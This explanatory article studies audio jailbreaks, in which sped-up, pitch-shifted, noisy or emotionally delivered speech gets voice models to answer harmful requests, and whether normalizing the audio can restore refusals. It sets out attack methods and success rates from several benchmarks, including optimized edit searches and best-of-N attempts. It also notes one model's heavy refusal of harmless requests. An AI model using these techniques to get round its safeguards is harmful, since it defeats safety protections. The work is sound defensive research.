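# Cleaning and normalizing spoken input as a defense against audio jailbreaks

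## How speech reaches a voice model and where a cleaning step fits

An audio language model takes in sound through a component called an audio encoder, without first turning it into text. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and an audio jailbreak is a spoken input that gets a model to answer one anyway. Some audio jailbreaks depend on clever wording, while others keep the words and change the sound. The attacker speeds up the recording, shifts its pitch or adds background noise, and a model that refused the original may answer the altered copy.

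One proposed defense is a normalizer, a step that processes incoming audio so that fast, slow, high-pitched, low-pitched and noisy versions of a sentence sound roughly alike when they reach the model. How much it can help depends on where it sits between the microphone and the answer, and on what the attacker did to the recording.

### From microphone to answer

A spoken request might last six seconds, about the average length of the plain harmful requests that Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026) synthesized to test ten open-source models in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*. The microphone turns air pressure into a voltage, and a converter samples that voltage, measuring it many thousands of times a second. The sampling rate limits the frequencies a recording can contain. For example, 16,000 samples a second can represent frequencies only up to 8,000 Hz. Applications deliver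 audio at various rates. OpenAI's Realtime API, an interface for building live voice applications, accepts 24,000 samples a second or either of two telephone formats.

The technical report for Qwen3.5-Omni, a large audio and video model (Qwen, 2026), describes the next steps. Software first resamples the audio to 16,000 samples a second, so the six-second request becomes 96,000 numbers. It then slides a 25-millisecond window along the waveform in steps of 10 milliseconds and measures the energy in each of 128 frequency bands. The bands follow the mel scale, which spaces them more closely at low frequencies, where human hearing makes finer distinctions. The result is a mel-spectrogram, a picture of the sound about 600 columns wide and 128 rows high. The audio encoder, a neural network that Qwen trained on 40 million hours of audio, shortens the time axis sixteenfold, producing one vector for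 every 160 milliseconds. The language model receives these 37 or 38 vectors instead of words and writes an answer. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a general design in which another component, an alignment projector, sits between the encoder and the language model and converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use.

Playing the same recording 25% faster, as on a sped-up tape, shortens it to 4.8 seconds and raises every frequency by 25%. The spectrogram now has 480 columns, and the encoder outputs 30 vectors. A listener hears the same words from a hurried, slightly squeaky speaker. But the language model receives a different, shorter sequence, and nothing in the pipeline guarantees that the refusal it learned for one sequence carries over to the other.

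A language model may refuse a request because its developers trained it to. A separate safety check, often called a guard, may also examine the request before the model answers, or the answer before the user hears it. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes a deployed voice product that checks inputs and outputs as the conversation unfolds, and can steer or interrupt a response, play a spoken warning or end the call. The earlier Qwen3-Omni, which Qwen (2025) built with separate modules for writing and speaking, lets an outside filter act on the written answer before the speaking module voices it. Such a filter doesn't receive the user's audio, so normalizing that audio can directly help only the components that take in the request as sound.

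### Transcribing first and listening directly

In older voice assistants, and many current ones, a speech recognizer transcribes the request, a text model answers the transcript, and a synthesizer reads the answer aloud. OpenAI's *Voice agents*, a guide for developers, recommends this chained design to anyone who wants to inspect the text between stages, for instance to run policy checks before the text model responds.

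In a chain where a recognizer transcribes speech for a text model, the text model doesn't receive the speaker's speed or pitch. If the recognizer gets the words right, the transcript is the same whether the person spoke quickly or slowly, so an audio edit can do damage only by causing transcription errors. The recognizer is therefore already an extreme normalizer, because it keeps the words and discards everything else. It also discards tone of voice, other speakers and background sounds, which is much of the reason for building models that take audio directly.

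In a direct system, whatever the encoder preserves reaches the language model. Luo and colleagues describe a tradeoff between two designs. Some models convert audio into discrete tokens, a fixed vocabulary of sound units, but this compression risks discarding acoustic cues that matter for safety. Others pass on continuous features, which keep the nuance but also give an attacker more to exploit.

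Many direct systems also produce a transcript, but a safety check on the transcript can pass one sentence while the model responds to a different one. This can happen because the transcript and the model's own reading of the audio come from different processes. In OpenAI's Realtime API, a separate recognizer makes the transcript alongside the response, and OpenAI tells developers to treat it as guidance "rather than precisely what the model heard".

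A normalizer fits naturally between capture and the encoder, where it can work on the waveform. Deployed systems already have a place for such a step. OpenAI's Realtime API offers optional noise reduction, with one setting for headsets and another for laptop or conference-room microphones. This filters the audio before it reaches the model or the software that decides when the user has stopped talking. OpenAI offers it to improve turn-taking and perception of the audio, and makes no claim about refusals. Whether the cleaned audio should go to the model, to a guard or to both is a separate design choice.

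### Edits and optimized perturbations

A normalizer may face two kinds of altered audio. An edit is an ordinary audible change, such as a change in speed, pitch or volume or added noise, that somebody makes without optimizing it against the model. An optimized perturbation is a small signal that an attacker computes against a particular model to change its output. Feng and colleagues distinguish the two as "signal transform" and "adversarial signal". *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024), a test suite for speech recognizers, also separates them, listing speed, tempo, pitch, resampling and white noise as digital augmentations and giving adversarial attacks their own category.

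Editing a clip requires an audio editor but no knowledge of the model. Feng and colleagues changed the tempo to between 0.80 and 1.25 times the original, the pitch to between 0.85 and 1.20 times, and the volume by anywhere from 12 decibels quieter to 6 decibels louder. They also used filters, noise, echo, compression and silence. The words were still recognizable after editing. On a sample of 160 edited clips, the speech recognizer Whisper got about 2% of words wrong on average.

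For an optimized perturbation the attacker solves a problem of roughly this form:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(M(x+\delta),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|\le\epsilon$$

Here $x$ is the recording, $\delta$ the added signal, $M$ the model, $y$ the output the attacker wants and $\mathcal{L}$ a measure of how far the model is from producing it. The bound $\epsilon$ keeps $\delta$ quiet. An attacker with access to the model's internals can calculate which way to nudge each sample and repeat this hundreds of times.

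Measured by signal-to-noise ratio, an edit such as a speed change alters speech far more than a small added perturbation does. A perturbation at 40 decibels has one hundredth the amplitude of the speech. Speeding the same speech up by a quarter makes its waveform, after the first moments, nearly unrelated to the original when the two are compared sample by sample. The difference between two unrelated signals of equal strength is larger than either, so the ratio is near minus 3 decibels. The edit is also robust, because its effect doesn't depend on the exact value of any sample.

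This is why a defense that works against one may not work against the other. The input-purifying defenses in Feng and colleagues' survey add random noise to drown out a precisely tuned $\delta$, which can work but does not slow down a sped-up voice. A speed corrector may undo the tempo change completely, but it also stretches any perturbation in the speech, which may or may not survive. A model's own robustness may not carry over between attacks either. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, found that Whisper's resistance to random noise did not extend to optimized perturbations far quieter than that noise. When a paper reports that a filter "defends against audio attacks," it is worth checking which attacks were tested before applying the result to a caller who has simply sped up a recording.

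### The formal aim of a normalizer

Write $e$ for an edit, $E$ for the set of edits the designer has in mind and $N$ for the normalizer. The aim is

$$N(e(x)) \approx N(x)\quad\text{for every utterance } x \text{ and every } e\in E.$$

Computer vision calls the same idea canonicalization. For example, a system might turn a tilted photograph upright before classifying it. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) defines it with the line above as an exact equality, and also requires the output to be a transformed version of the input. Without that requirement, a normalizer that replaced every recording with silence would meet the definition. For speech, the reasonable counterpart is that $N(x)$ must still carry what the speaker said.

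If the equality held exactly, then $M(N(e(x))) = M(N(x))$. The model would treat the sped-up copy the same way as the plain copy, and an attacker would gain nothing by editing the audio. But a perfect normalizer only makes the model's responses consistent. If the model answers the plain recording of a harmful request, it will answer every edited version too, so refusals have to come from something other than the normalizer.

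In practice the equality fails for several reasons. Lindner and colleagues assume that the designer specifies the set of transformations in advance and that it contains whatever the input has undergone. If an attacker uses echo against a normalizer built for speed and pitch, the echo is outside $E$ and the equality isn't guaranteed. The standard theory also assumes that the transformations form a group, which among other things means that each has an exact inverse. Rotation has one, but added noise and lossy compression don't. Even the tape-style speed-up above can't be fully reversed, because it pushes everything over 6,400 Hz past the 8,000 Hz ceiling, and slowing the clip back down can't restore what resampling removed. *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) extends the idea to transformations that need not form a group, but information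 lost in a transformation still can't be recovered.

The normalizer also has to estimate which edit was made, if any, since a slow recording may come from an attacker or from a slow talker. Lindner and colleagues handle the image version of this problem by searching for the transformation that makes the picture look most typical of the training data, though they warn that the most typical version isn't always the correct one. On rotated objects, a standard classifier's accuracy rose from 48.0% to 60.7% with one measure of typicality, but was 48.3% with another. They also found that correcting an image that was already upright can reduce accuracy, so they added a gate that leaves normal-looking inputs alone. The size of these effects may differ for audio, but harm to unedited inputs is a concern there too, since most people who talk to a voice assistant haven't edited their speech.

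Normalization may leave two versions of a clip only approximately equal. Optimized perturbations exist because models can respond very differently to nearly identical inputs, so two normalized clips that sound the same to a person may still get different answers. An attacker can also try many edited copies. If the remaining variation gives each copy a 2% chance of success, and the chances are independent, then at least one of twenty copies succeeds with probability $1-0.98^{20}$, or about 33%.

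Pushing harder toward equality can make a model miss changes that matter. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that defending image classifiers against small meaningless changes made them worse at detecting small meaningful ones. The same problem could arise in speech. Flattening the pitch contour can turn a question into a statement, and in Mandarin it can change the word. Suppressing background sound can remove the engine rattle a user is asking about.

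### What the measures count

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. For $n$ requests, with $\tilde{x}_i$ the attacked version of request $i$ and $J$ a judge that returns 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, Feng and colleagues' definition amounts to

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(\tilde{x}_i,\,M(\tilde{x}_i)\big).$$

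Some work on optimized perturbations uses the same name for a different quantity, the share of attacks that produce the attacker's chosen output, such as a particular transcript. The number of attempts also matters. When Feng and colleagues tried twenty versions of a request, they counted the attack as a success if any one version worked.

Word error rate measures comprehension. It adds up the substituted, deleted and inserted words in a transcript and divides by the number of words actually spoken:

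$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{S+D+I}{W}$$

Inserted words can push the word error rate above 100%. Shah and colleagues subtract the rate on clean speech from the rate on distorted speech to measure the damage done by the distortion, and the same method works for a normalizer. Word error rate weights all words equally, so losing "not" from "do not send the money" counts as one error in five words, or 20%, even though it reverses the request.

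The benign refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the system refuses. Added delay is the extra time before the user gets a response. In Feng and colleagues' tests, a guard took 0.136 seconds per request. A step that long would be very noticeable in the smaller Qwen3.5-Omni model, for which Qwen gives a theoretical time to first sound of 0.235 seconds. The average delay also depends on which requests are counted. With the guard on, the mean time for requests that every model refused fell from 2.8 to 2.0 seconds, because blocked requests skipped the language model.

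The attack success rate has a weakness that matters more for normalizers than for most defenses. Feng and colleagues' judge marks a response as harmful only if it contains usable harmful content, so refusals, vague answers and answers that avoid the harmful part all score zero. This is a sensible way to measure harm, but a normalizer that distorts the speech so badly that the model replies about something else will also push the rate toward zero, as if it had restored the model's refusals. The benign refusal rate may not reveal the problem, because Feng and colleagues say it records only whether the system refused, not whether the answer was useful.

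A low attack success rate can mislead even with no defense in place. Of their ten models, MOSS-Audio-4B had the lowest average rate, 5.3%, but it also refused 56% of harmless requests. The larger MOSS-Audio-8B had an attack success rate of 27% and refused 12% of harmless requests. The smaller model may be overcautious, or it may fail to understand much of what it receives; under the judge's rules, "I can't do that" counts as a refusal whether the stated reason is safety or inability. To tell whether a normalizer has restored a model's refusals or broken its comprehension, an experimenter has to count explicit refusals of the harmful requests and also check that the model still answers the speaker's question when harmless speech goes through the same normalizer.

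## How much edits weaken refusals and how much could be restored

A normalizer can only give back refusals that editing took away, so the most it could achieve is a difference between two attack success rates:

$$R_k = A_k(\text{edited}) - A_k(\text{plain})$$

Here $A_k$ is the attack success rate when the attacker gets $k$ attempts at each request, with the same $k$ on both sides. $R_k$ measures the refusals that a perfect normalizer would restore, so a real one would restore fewer.

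Plain harmful requests can succeed at a substantial rate even when the audio is unedited. In *JALMBench* (2025), a test suite that Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) presented at ICLR, they succeeded 21.5% of the time as speech and 17.0% as text, averaged over twelve models. Correcting speed or removing noise would not lower the speech rate, because these recordings contain no edit to undo. Replacing the speech with a transcript might gain some of the 4.5-point difference, but that gain would come from switching to text.

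### One edit at a time

*Jailbreak-AudioBench* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed breakdown by edit. Its dataset contains 4,700 harmful questions as synthetic speech, with 20 edited copies of each. Some edits played the clip at 0.5 or 1.5 times its original speed without changing the pitch. Others shifted the pitch up or down by 4 or 8 semitones without changing the duration (8 semitones up multiplies every frequency by about 1.6). The remaining edits made the opening second louder, raised the pitch in steps through the sentence, added crowd, machine or white noise, imitated a celebrity's voice, or added laughter or screaming.

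The noise was probably 30 decibels quieter than the speech, although the paper gives the signal-to-noise ratio as minus 30 decibels. That ratio would mean the noise had a thousand times the power of the speech, yet most models still answered at close to their usual rates.

Each model received each clip once. An attack counted as a success if the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 classified the response as harmful and the response was longer than 50 words. The table gives results for the more explicit requests, 2,497 for the open models and 262 for GPT-4o-Audio, which cost more to test. The first column of figures is the attack success rate in percent, and the others are changes from it in percentage points.

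| Model | Unedited | Speed ×0.5 | Speed ×1.5 | Pitch −8 | Pitch +8 | Crowd noise | White noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN-7B | 31.4 | +13.3 | +14.3 | +2.8 | +8.8 | +16.1 | +7.0 |
| SALMONN-13B | 31.3 | +16.8 | −22.9 | +11.5 | +24.1 | +27.6 | +22.3 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 18.2 | +1.6 | −2.2 | −0.2 | +7.9 | +1.9 | −4.3 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 16.8 | −4.4 | +1.1 | −5.1 | −3.2 | −7.7 | −4.6 |
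| VITA-1.5 | 3.7 | +2.2 | −0.5 | +3.0 | +4.4 | +4.4 | +0.4 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 0.7 | +0.4 | +1.5 | 0 | +1.2 | +0.8 | 0 |

The two SALMONN models, which are older and open, could gain the most from a normalizer. Shifting the pitch by 4 semitones raised the share of requests SALMONN-7B answered by only 1.0 point when the shift was down and 3.6 points when it was up, but adding machine noise raised it by 20.3 points and making the opening ten times louder raised it by 21.4. No edit added more than 1.7 points for GPT-4o-Audio. It answered 2 of the 262 plain requests, so a rise of 1.5 points means four more answers. With twenty edits tested, a rise that small could easily be chance.

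Many edits lower the attack success rate. On SALMONN-13B, it fell from 31.3% to 8.4% when the speech was played at 1.5 times its normal speed. The model may have refused more often or failed to understand the words, and the scoring can't distinguish between the two. In either case, a normalizer that restored the original speed would return the rate to 31.3%. Normalizing every input can therefore make some individual attacks more successful, although this is less of a concern because an attacker would avoid edits that don't work.

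Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, tested single edits over much wider ranges, using 159 spoken requests. They varied speed from a quarter to four times normal, pitch by up to 10 semitones either way, and volume from a hundredth to a hundred times the original. They also added echo, music, background speech and noise. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the open model DiVA, no single edit raised attack success by more than about 5 percentage points, or eight requests. Even that figure is probably too high, since the largest of so many results tends to be inflated by chance. Above three times normal speed, attack success dropped almost to zero, probably because the words were hard to make out.

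So for the commercial models of 2024, one ordinary edit tried once left a normalizer very little to restore.

### Why the same edit affects models differently

Cheng and colleagues looked for an explanation by plotting how three of the models represented the edited clips. They used t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional features as points on a plane. In the output of all three audio encoders, clips grouped by edit type more than by meaning. For example, slowed-down clips lay near other slowed-down clips, whatever the speaker was asking for.

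The models diverged after that. By layer 8 of Qwen2-Audio's language model, clips were grouped by meaning, and by layer 31 the edited clips lay close to the originals. MiniCPM-o-2.6 showed the same shift only partly, and SALMONN-7B kept the edits separate throughout. Cheng and colleagues conclude that Qwen2-Audio normalizes edited speech internally, which would explain why editing helped attackers so little. It would also mean that an external normalizer would help such a model little. The idea is plausible, but it rests on t-SNE plots of three models, and t-SNE can distort distances.

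In *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, Qian and Li (2026) used a commercial synthesizer to speak 95 harmful requests in several styles without changing the words, and tried each version once on Qwen2-Audio. The jailbreak succeeded for 4 requests in a neutral style, 32 in a fast style and 38 in a panicked style. The single-attempt increase in success rate over neutral speech, $R_1$, was therefore about 29 percentage points for fast speech and 36 for panicked speech.

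The fast version ran at 235 words a minute and the neutral one at 150, a ratio of 1.57. This is close to the 1.5 times speed-up that added only 1.1 points for Qwen2-Audio in Jailbreak-AudioBench. The two experiments used different requests and judges, which may account for some of the conflict. They also produced fast speech differently. Jailbreak-AudioBench compressed a finished recording, while the other experiment used a synthesizer told to speak quickly, which may change stress and articulation as well as tempo. If those other changes weakened the refusals, a tempo corrector would slow the speech down without removing the cause. Neither experiment shows whether they did.

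Qian and Li had also set every clip to the same loudness and resampled it to 16,000 samples a second. The effect persisted despite these two standard normalizing steps.

### Combinations chosen to defeat refusals

Attackers can also combine edits and search for the most effective combination. In *Audio Jailbreak*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, AJailBench, by converting 1,495 text jailbreak prompts to speech. They then searched for damaging combinations of trimming, fading, volume changes, pitch shifts, time-stretching, natural noises and inaudible tones. They used Bayesian optimization, which picks the next setting to try based on earlier results, to make the model's reply as unlike a refusal as possible. Human listeners helped set limits on each edit so that the request stayed recognizable. Each operation is an ordinary edit, but because the search tunes the combination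 against the model, the attack falls between an edit and an optimized perturbation.

Attack success rose for all five models tested:

| Model | Before the search | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.5% | 31.4% |
| SALMONN | 35.6% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 49.1% | 52.6% |
| DiVA | 58.0% | 67.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.1% | 73.7% |

Song and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the response contained no stock refusal phrase such as "Sorry, I can't", so these rates include confused replies as well as harmful answers. Their separate measure of policy violations moved in the opposite direction, falling for every model (from 35.0% to 24.9% for GPT-4o). That comparison may be unsound. The "before" figures for violations match those for the full benchmark, but the other "before" figures do not, which suggests that the before and after violation figures cover different prompts.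 But the relevance of the replies also fell for all five models, and those figures don't have the same problem.

Some of the lost refusals probably turned into muddled answers. Cleaning the audio could restore those refusals, but the prompts were already jailbreaks before anyone edited the sound, so cleaning could also help the model understand a jailbreak that the edits had garbled.

### Twenty attempts against one

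The newest broad measurements come from Feng and colleagues, who tested 100 harmful requests on ten open models. With no defense, the average attack success rates were:

- 0.071 for plain speech
- 0.223 for the best of 20 versions with signal edits, such as changes to tempo, pitch or noise
- 0.458 for the best of 20 versions that varied language, accent, emotion, age, gender and speaking rate

Subtracting the plain-speech rate from the edited-speech rate gives 0.152. This is an upper bound on $R_{20}$, the share of requests for which undoing signal edits would restore a refusal when both kinds of speech get 20 attempts. Plain speech got only one attempt and edited speech got 20, so the difference is $A_{20}(\text{edited}) - A_1(\text{plain})$, and giving plain speech more attempts could only raise its rate and shrink the difference.

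How far the measured gap of 0.152 overstates the true gap depends on how much the model's answers vary. Feng and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. Playing the same recording 20 times should then produce nearly the same answer each time, so the true gap in their experiment is probably close to 0.152. If a product samples its answers at random, repeating the plain recording improves the attacker's chances, and the gap could be quite different.

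Hughes and colleagues compared edited and plain audio using random sampling and 500 tries per request for each. Edited audio succeeded 3 times as often as plain audio on GPT-4o and 4.75 times as often on Gemini 1.5 Pro. If edited audio succeeds $r$ times as often, a perfect normalizer would remove a fraction $1 - 1/r$ of the successes, which is 67% for GPT-4o and 79% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The corresponding figure from Feng and colleagues is $0.152/0.223$, or 68%. These figures are close partly by luck, since the experiments differ so much, but in all three cases most of the successes against edited speech depended on the edits.

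Hughes and colleagues tested single edits and, later, an attack that combined several edits and drew new settings for every attempt. The later result is much more hopeful for normalizers. No particular setting worked reliably, and when they replayed the exact audio files that had jailbroken Gemini 1.5 Flash, the files worked again only 15% of the time on average. A normalizer would have to remove the variety that repeated editing creates, and correcting a single speed or pitch would not do that.

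The effect of signal edits also varied widely across Feng and colleagues' ten models. The edits raised attack success by 0.40 on Audio Flamingo 3, from 0.22 to 0.62, but by only 0.01 on Qwen3-Omni, from 0 to 0.01. Four models account for about three quarters of the total increase. On another four, the increase was 0.05 or less, or at most five more successful attacks per 100 requests. Undoing signal edits on those four models would gain almost nothing, even with a perfect normalizer.

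Jailbreak-AudioBench includes a similar attack, which tries 32 combinations of edits on each request. The attack raised the success rate from 31.6% to 85.1% on SALMONN-7B, from 13.3% to 48.8% on Qwen2-Audio and from 0.7% to 8.4% on GPT-4o-Audio. These increases have the same flaw, because they compare 32 attempts with one. Every combination also included a celebrity accent or an emotional delivery, which a speed or noise corrector would not remove.

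### Which changes signal cleaning can undo

Even the 0.152 figure assumes a normalizer that reverses every edit, and some signal edits are far easier to reverse than others. Software can easily level the volume and trim added silence. It can correct tempo and pitch approximately if it estimates the change correctly. After noise, echo, filtering or lossy compression, it can at best produce a reasonable reconstruction of the original audio.

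Feng and colleagues also combined these edits in an attack that drew from nine categories, each with five to eight active settings plus the option of no change. If every option in a category were equally likely, an edited clip would carry between seven and eight edits on average. A normalizer that fixed tempo and pitch perfectly would still leave five or six others.

Cleaning and normalizing the audio cannot close most of the larger gap, from 0.071 to 0.458. The attack chose among ten languages, and only 283 of its 2,000 clips were in English, including the 100 unaltered ones. So more than nine in ten of the altered clips were translations. Signal processing can slow down fast speech, and re-synthesis in a standard voice might remove an accent or an angry tone, but neither would change the language. Feng and colleagues' results do not show how much of the 0.387 difference came from language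 and how much from delivery.

Qian and Li give some idea of the effect of delivery alone, because they kept the wording and language of each request the same across styles. For 40 of 95 requests, at least one of five styles in the same synthetic voice, including the neutral one, jailbroke Qwen2-Audio. On GPT-4o's audio model, at least one of six styles, one of them in a different voice, succeeded for 15 of 95 requests (15.8%), compared with 2.1% for a single neutral attempt. They also asked three people to read 20 of the requests aloud in a panicked voice, and 25 of the 60 recordings got harmful answers from the model. These recordings were unedited, so there was no original version to restore. A normalizer would have to treat a frightened voice as a distortion and flatten it, which could remove information that a voice assistant needs in a real emergency.

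### Current commercial models

All the commercial results above come from older versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Feng and colleagues tested newer models, but only open ones.

OpenAI's July 2026 system card for GPT-Live covers a much more recent voice product. On difficult synthetic spoken prompts about illicit behavior, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.97 for safety, against 0.63 for the older Advanced Voice Mode. On difficult prompts from real conversations, the scores were 0.97 and 0.74. OpenAI does not describe either set as edited. Its red teamers, people hired to look for failures, tested "audio-specific perturbations", and OpenAI reports that later rounds confirmed its fixes were robust. But the card gives no attack success rate for sped-up, pitch-shifted or noisy speech, so it can't be used to calculate how many refusals could be restored.

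A strong score on plain speech doesn't show how well a model will refuse altered speech. In Feng and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-Omni and Fun-Audio-Chat gave no harmful answers to the 100 plain requests. Signal edits raised the rate of harmful answers only to 0.01 and 0.03, respectively, but changes of language and delivery raised it to 0.24 and 0.44.

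## Resampling and correcting speed and pitch

Changes to speed and pitch seem to be the easiest edits to reverse when the size of the change is known, because a single number describes each one. If an attacker has played a clip 1.5 times too fast, stretching it by a factor of 1.5 should restore the original speed. Software does this routinely, though it leaves artifacts in the speech. Estimating that factor from the recording alone is much harder.

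### Sample rate, tempo and pitch

Converting the sample rate changes how many numbers describe each second of sound. Duration and pitch stay the same, but frequencies above half the new rate are lost. Going from 16,000 to 14,000 samples a second removes frequencies between 7,000 and 8,000 Hz, which in speech are mostly part of the hiss in sounds like "s" and "f". The converter has to filter that band out first, or it reappears at lower frequencies. For example, a 7,500 Hz tone sampled 14,000 times a second comes out at 6,500 Hz. Converting back to 16,000 samples a second doesn't restore the missing band.

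People confuse resampling with a speed change because the same tool can do both. If you take a recording with 16,000 samples a second and label it as having 20,000, it plays 25% faster and higher in pitch. *Improving Automatic Speech Recognition for Speakers Treated for Oral Cancer* (2026) describes this method, followed by conversion back to the original rate, and calls the result a time-stretch combined with a change in the apparent length of the speaker's vocal tract.

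A tempo change alters a clip's duration but not its pitch, and a pitch shift does the reverse. Software usually shifts pitch by combining a tempo change with resampling. *Regularizing Learnable Feature Extraction for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) changes the tempo first and then resamples the clip to its original duration, and *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (2026) calls this the most general way to shift pitch. To raise a voice by 8 semitones, the software stretches the clip to $2^{8/12} \approx 1.587$ times its length at constant pitch, then plays it 1.587 times as fast.

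| Operation | Duration | Pitch | Vocal-tract resonances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample-rate conversion | same | same | same |
| Speed change, as on a tape | changes | changes | change |
| Tempo change | changes | same | same |
| Plain pitch shift | same | changes | change |
| Pitch shift that preserves resonances | same | changes | same |

The resonances in the last column come from the throat and mouth, which act as a tube that strengthens some frequencies and weakens others. They depend on the tube's size and shape, so they stay roughly the same when a speaker raises the pitch of their voice, but a plain pitch shift moves them along with the pitch.

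Like a tape-style speed-up, a plain upward pitch shift loses bandwidth. At 16,000 samples a second, raising a voice by 8 semitones and lowering it again leaves nothing above 5,040 Hz. A downward shift leaves the top of the range empty but discards nothing. If the clip arrives at 24,000 samples a second, the ceiling is 12,000 Hz, and content up to about 7,560 Hz survives the upward shift. A normalizer should therefore correct speed and pitch before the system resamples the audio to 16,000 samples a second.

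### Stretching a clip step by step

*Regularizing Learnable Feature Extraction* uses waveform-similarity overlap-add (WSOLA) to make speech longer without lowering its pitch. WSOLA cuts the recording into short overlapping pieces and puts them back together with different spacing.

Suppose an attacker has sped up a six-second request to last four seconds, and the normalizer stretches it by $\alpha = 1.5$. The software copies 40-millisecond pieces (640 samples) from the input and places one in the output every $H = 320$ samples. To get the right length, it must advance through the input by only $H/\alpha \approx 213$ samples each time.

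1. Copy the first 640 samples and fade them in and out with a smooth window.
2. Move to the nominal position of the next piece, 213 samples further on in the input.
3. Try every starting point within a few milliseconds of that position. Choose the one whose waveform best matches what originally followed the previous piece.
4. Fade the chosen piece in and out, add it to the output 320 samples after the previous one, and return to step 2.

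In symbols, piece $m$ starts at input position $p_m = mH/\alpha + \delta_m$, with

$$\delta_m = \arg\max_{|\delta|\le\Delta}\ \sum_{n} x(p_{m-1}+H+n)\;x(mH/\alpha+\delta+n).$$

The search aligns the voice's cycles where pieces overlap. A 120 Hz voice repeats roughly every 133 samples. If two overlapping pieces were half a cycle apart, the peaks of one would fall on the troughs of the other and much of the voice would cancel. The search window therefore has to span at least one full cycle of the lowest-pitched voice it is meant to handle.

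The method works well on vowels, which repeat, and less well on a consonant like "t", which is a single burst. The damage starts with the attacker's speed-up. With the same pieces and a speed-up of 1.5, the software advances 480 samples at a time. If the search leaves the pieces at their nominal positions, a burst midway between two of them falls in the faded edges of both. It becomes two faint clicks 10 milliseconds apart, each at about 15% of the burst's original strength. When the normalizer stretches the clip again, it cannot detect that the two clicks came from a single "t", and it may copy them more than once.

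Joins also accumulate across the two steps. The speed-up places a piece every 20 milliseconds over four seconds, and the correction does the same over six, so the corrected clip contains about 500 joins in new places. A listener may notice only slight roughness, but the clip still differs from the original. Above double speed, these settings skip parts of the input entirely. At triple speed, a third of the recording never reaches the output, and stretching the clip afterward can't recover it.

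### Estimating rate and pitch

A normalizer has to measure the speaker's speed and pitch before it can correct them. *VoXtream2* (2026), a paper on speech synthesis with a controllable speaking rate, measures rate by aligning the audio with its phonemes, grouping them into syllables and counting syllables per second over a three-second sliding window. At four syllables a second, a window contains about 12, so one miscounted syllable shifts the estimate by about 8%. A longer window gives a steadier estimate but adds delay. The paper also treats short-term fluctuation around the target rate as a normal part of human speech, which is a reason to apply one correction to the whole clip and preserve its internal rhythm.

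Pitch trackers estimate the fundamental frequency, the rate at which the vocal folds open and close. A simple tracker compares a stretch of speech with delayed copies of itself and finds the delay $\tau$ at which they match best. The frequency is then the sample rate divided by $\tau$. At 16,000 samples a second, a delay of 84 samples means 190 Hz. A repeating wave also matches itself after two cycles, so trackers sometimes report half the true frequency. If the normalizer's target is 150 Hz and the tracker reports a 190 Hz voice as 95 Hz, the normalizer will raise the voice to 300 Hz. Taking the median estimate over many short frames prevents most such errors.

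With $\hat r$ and $\hat f$ for the measured rate and frequency, and $r_{\text{ref}}$ and $f_{\text{ref}}$ for the targets, the voice is

$$\text{semitones} = 12\log_2\frac{\hat f}{f_{\text{ref}}}$$

above the target. The normalizer should change the duration by $\alpha = \hat r/r_{\text{ref}}$ and multiply every frequency by $\rho = f_{\text{ref}}/\hat f$. It can do both in one pass by stretching the clip by $\alpha\rho$ at constant pitch and then resampling it to play $\rho$ times as fast. This needs one round of cutting and joining instead of two. For a tape-style speed-up of 25%, rate and pitch both rise by the same ratio, so $\alpha = 1.25$, $\rho = 0.8$ and $\alpha\rho = 1$. The stretch drops out and resampling alone does the correction, with no joins at all.

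That cancellation holds only if the original speaker was exactly at both targets, and real speakers rarely are. The fast speech that Qian and Li synthesized would have to be stretched by a factor of 1.57 to return to the neutral rate of 150 words a minute. A normalizer that has only the fast clip has to guess that neutral rate. If the speaker's usual rate was 180 words a minute, the same correction makes them sound unnaturally slow.

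### A voice at 190 Hz

Pitch has the same problem. Suppose a man speaks at 120 Hz and an attacker raises the recording by 8 semitones:

$$120 \times 2^{8/12} \approx 190\ \text{Hz}$$

Many women and some men normally speak at around 190 Hz. A pitch tracker measures the same pitch for a man's voice edited to that frequency as for a woman speaking naturally, so no rule based on pitch alone can correct the first without also altering the second.

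The resonances carry more information. If the vocal tract were a plain tube of length $L$, closed at the vocal folds and open at the lips, its resonances would fall at $c/4L$, $3c/4L$ and $5c/4L$, where $c$ is the speed of sound, about 350 meters a second in warm, moist air. The table applies these formulas to the two speakers, using typical adult tract lengths and a normalizer that aims for 120 Hz.

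| Voice | Pitch | First three resonances | Implied tract length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, unedited | 120 Hz | 500, 1,500, 2,500 Hz | 17.5 cm |
| Man, raised 8 semitones | 190 Hz | 794, 2,381, 3,969 Hz | 11.0 cm |
| Woman, unedited | 190 Hz | 600, 1,800, 3,000 Hz | 14.6 cm |
| Woman, after "correction" | 120 Hz | 378, 1,134, 1,890 Hz | 23.1 cm |

An 11-centimeter vocal tract would belong to a small child, but small children usually speak well above 190 Hz. The mismatch suggests that somebody has edited the clip. The woman's pitch and resonances are consistent with each other, so a normalizer that checks both could leave her speech unchanged.

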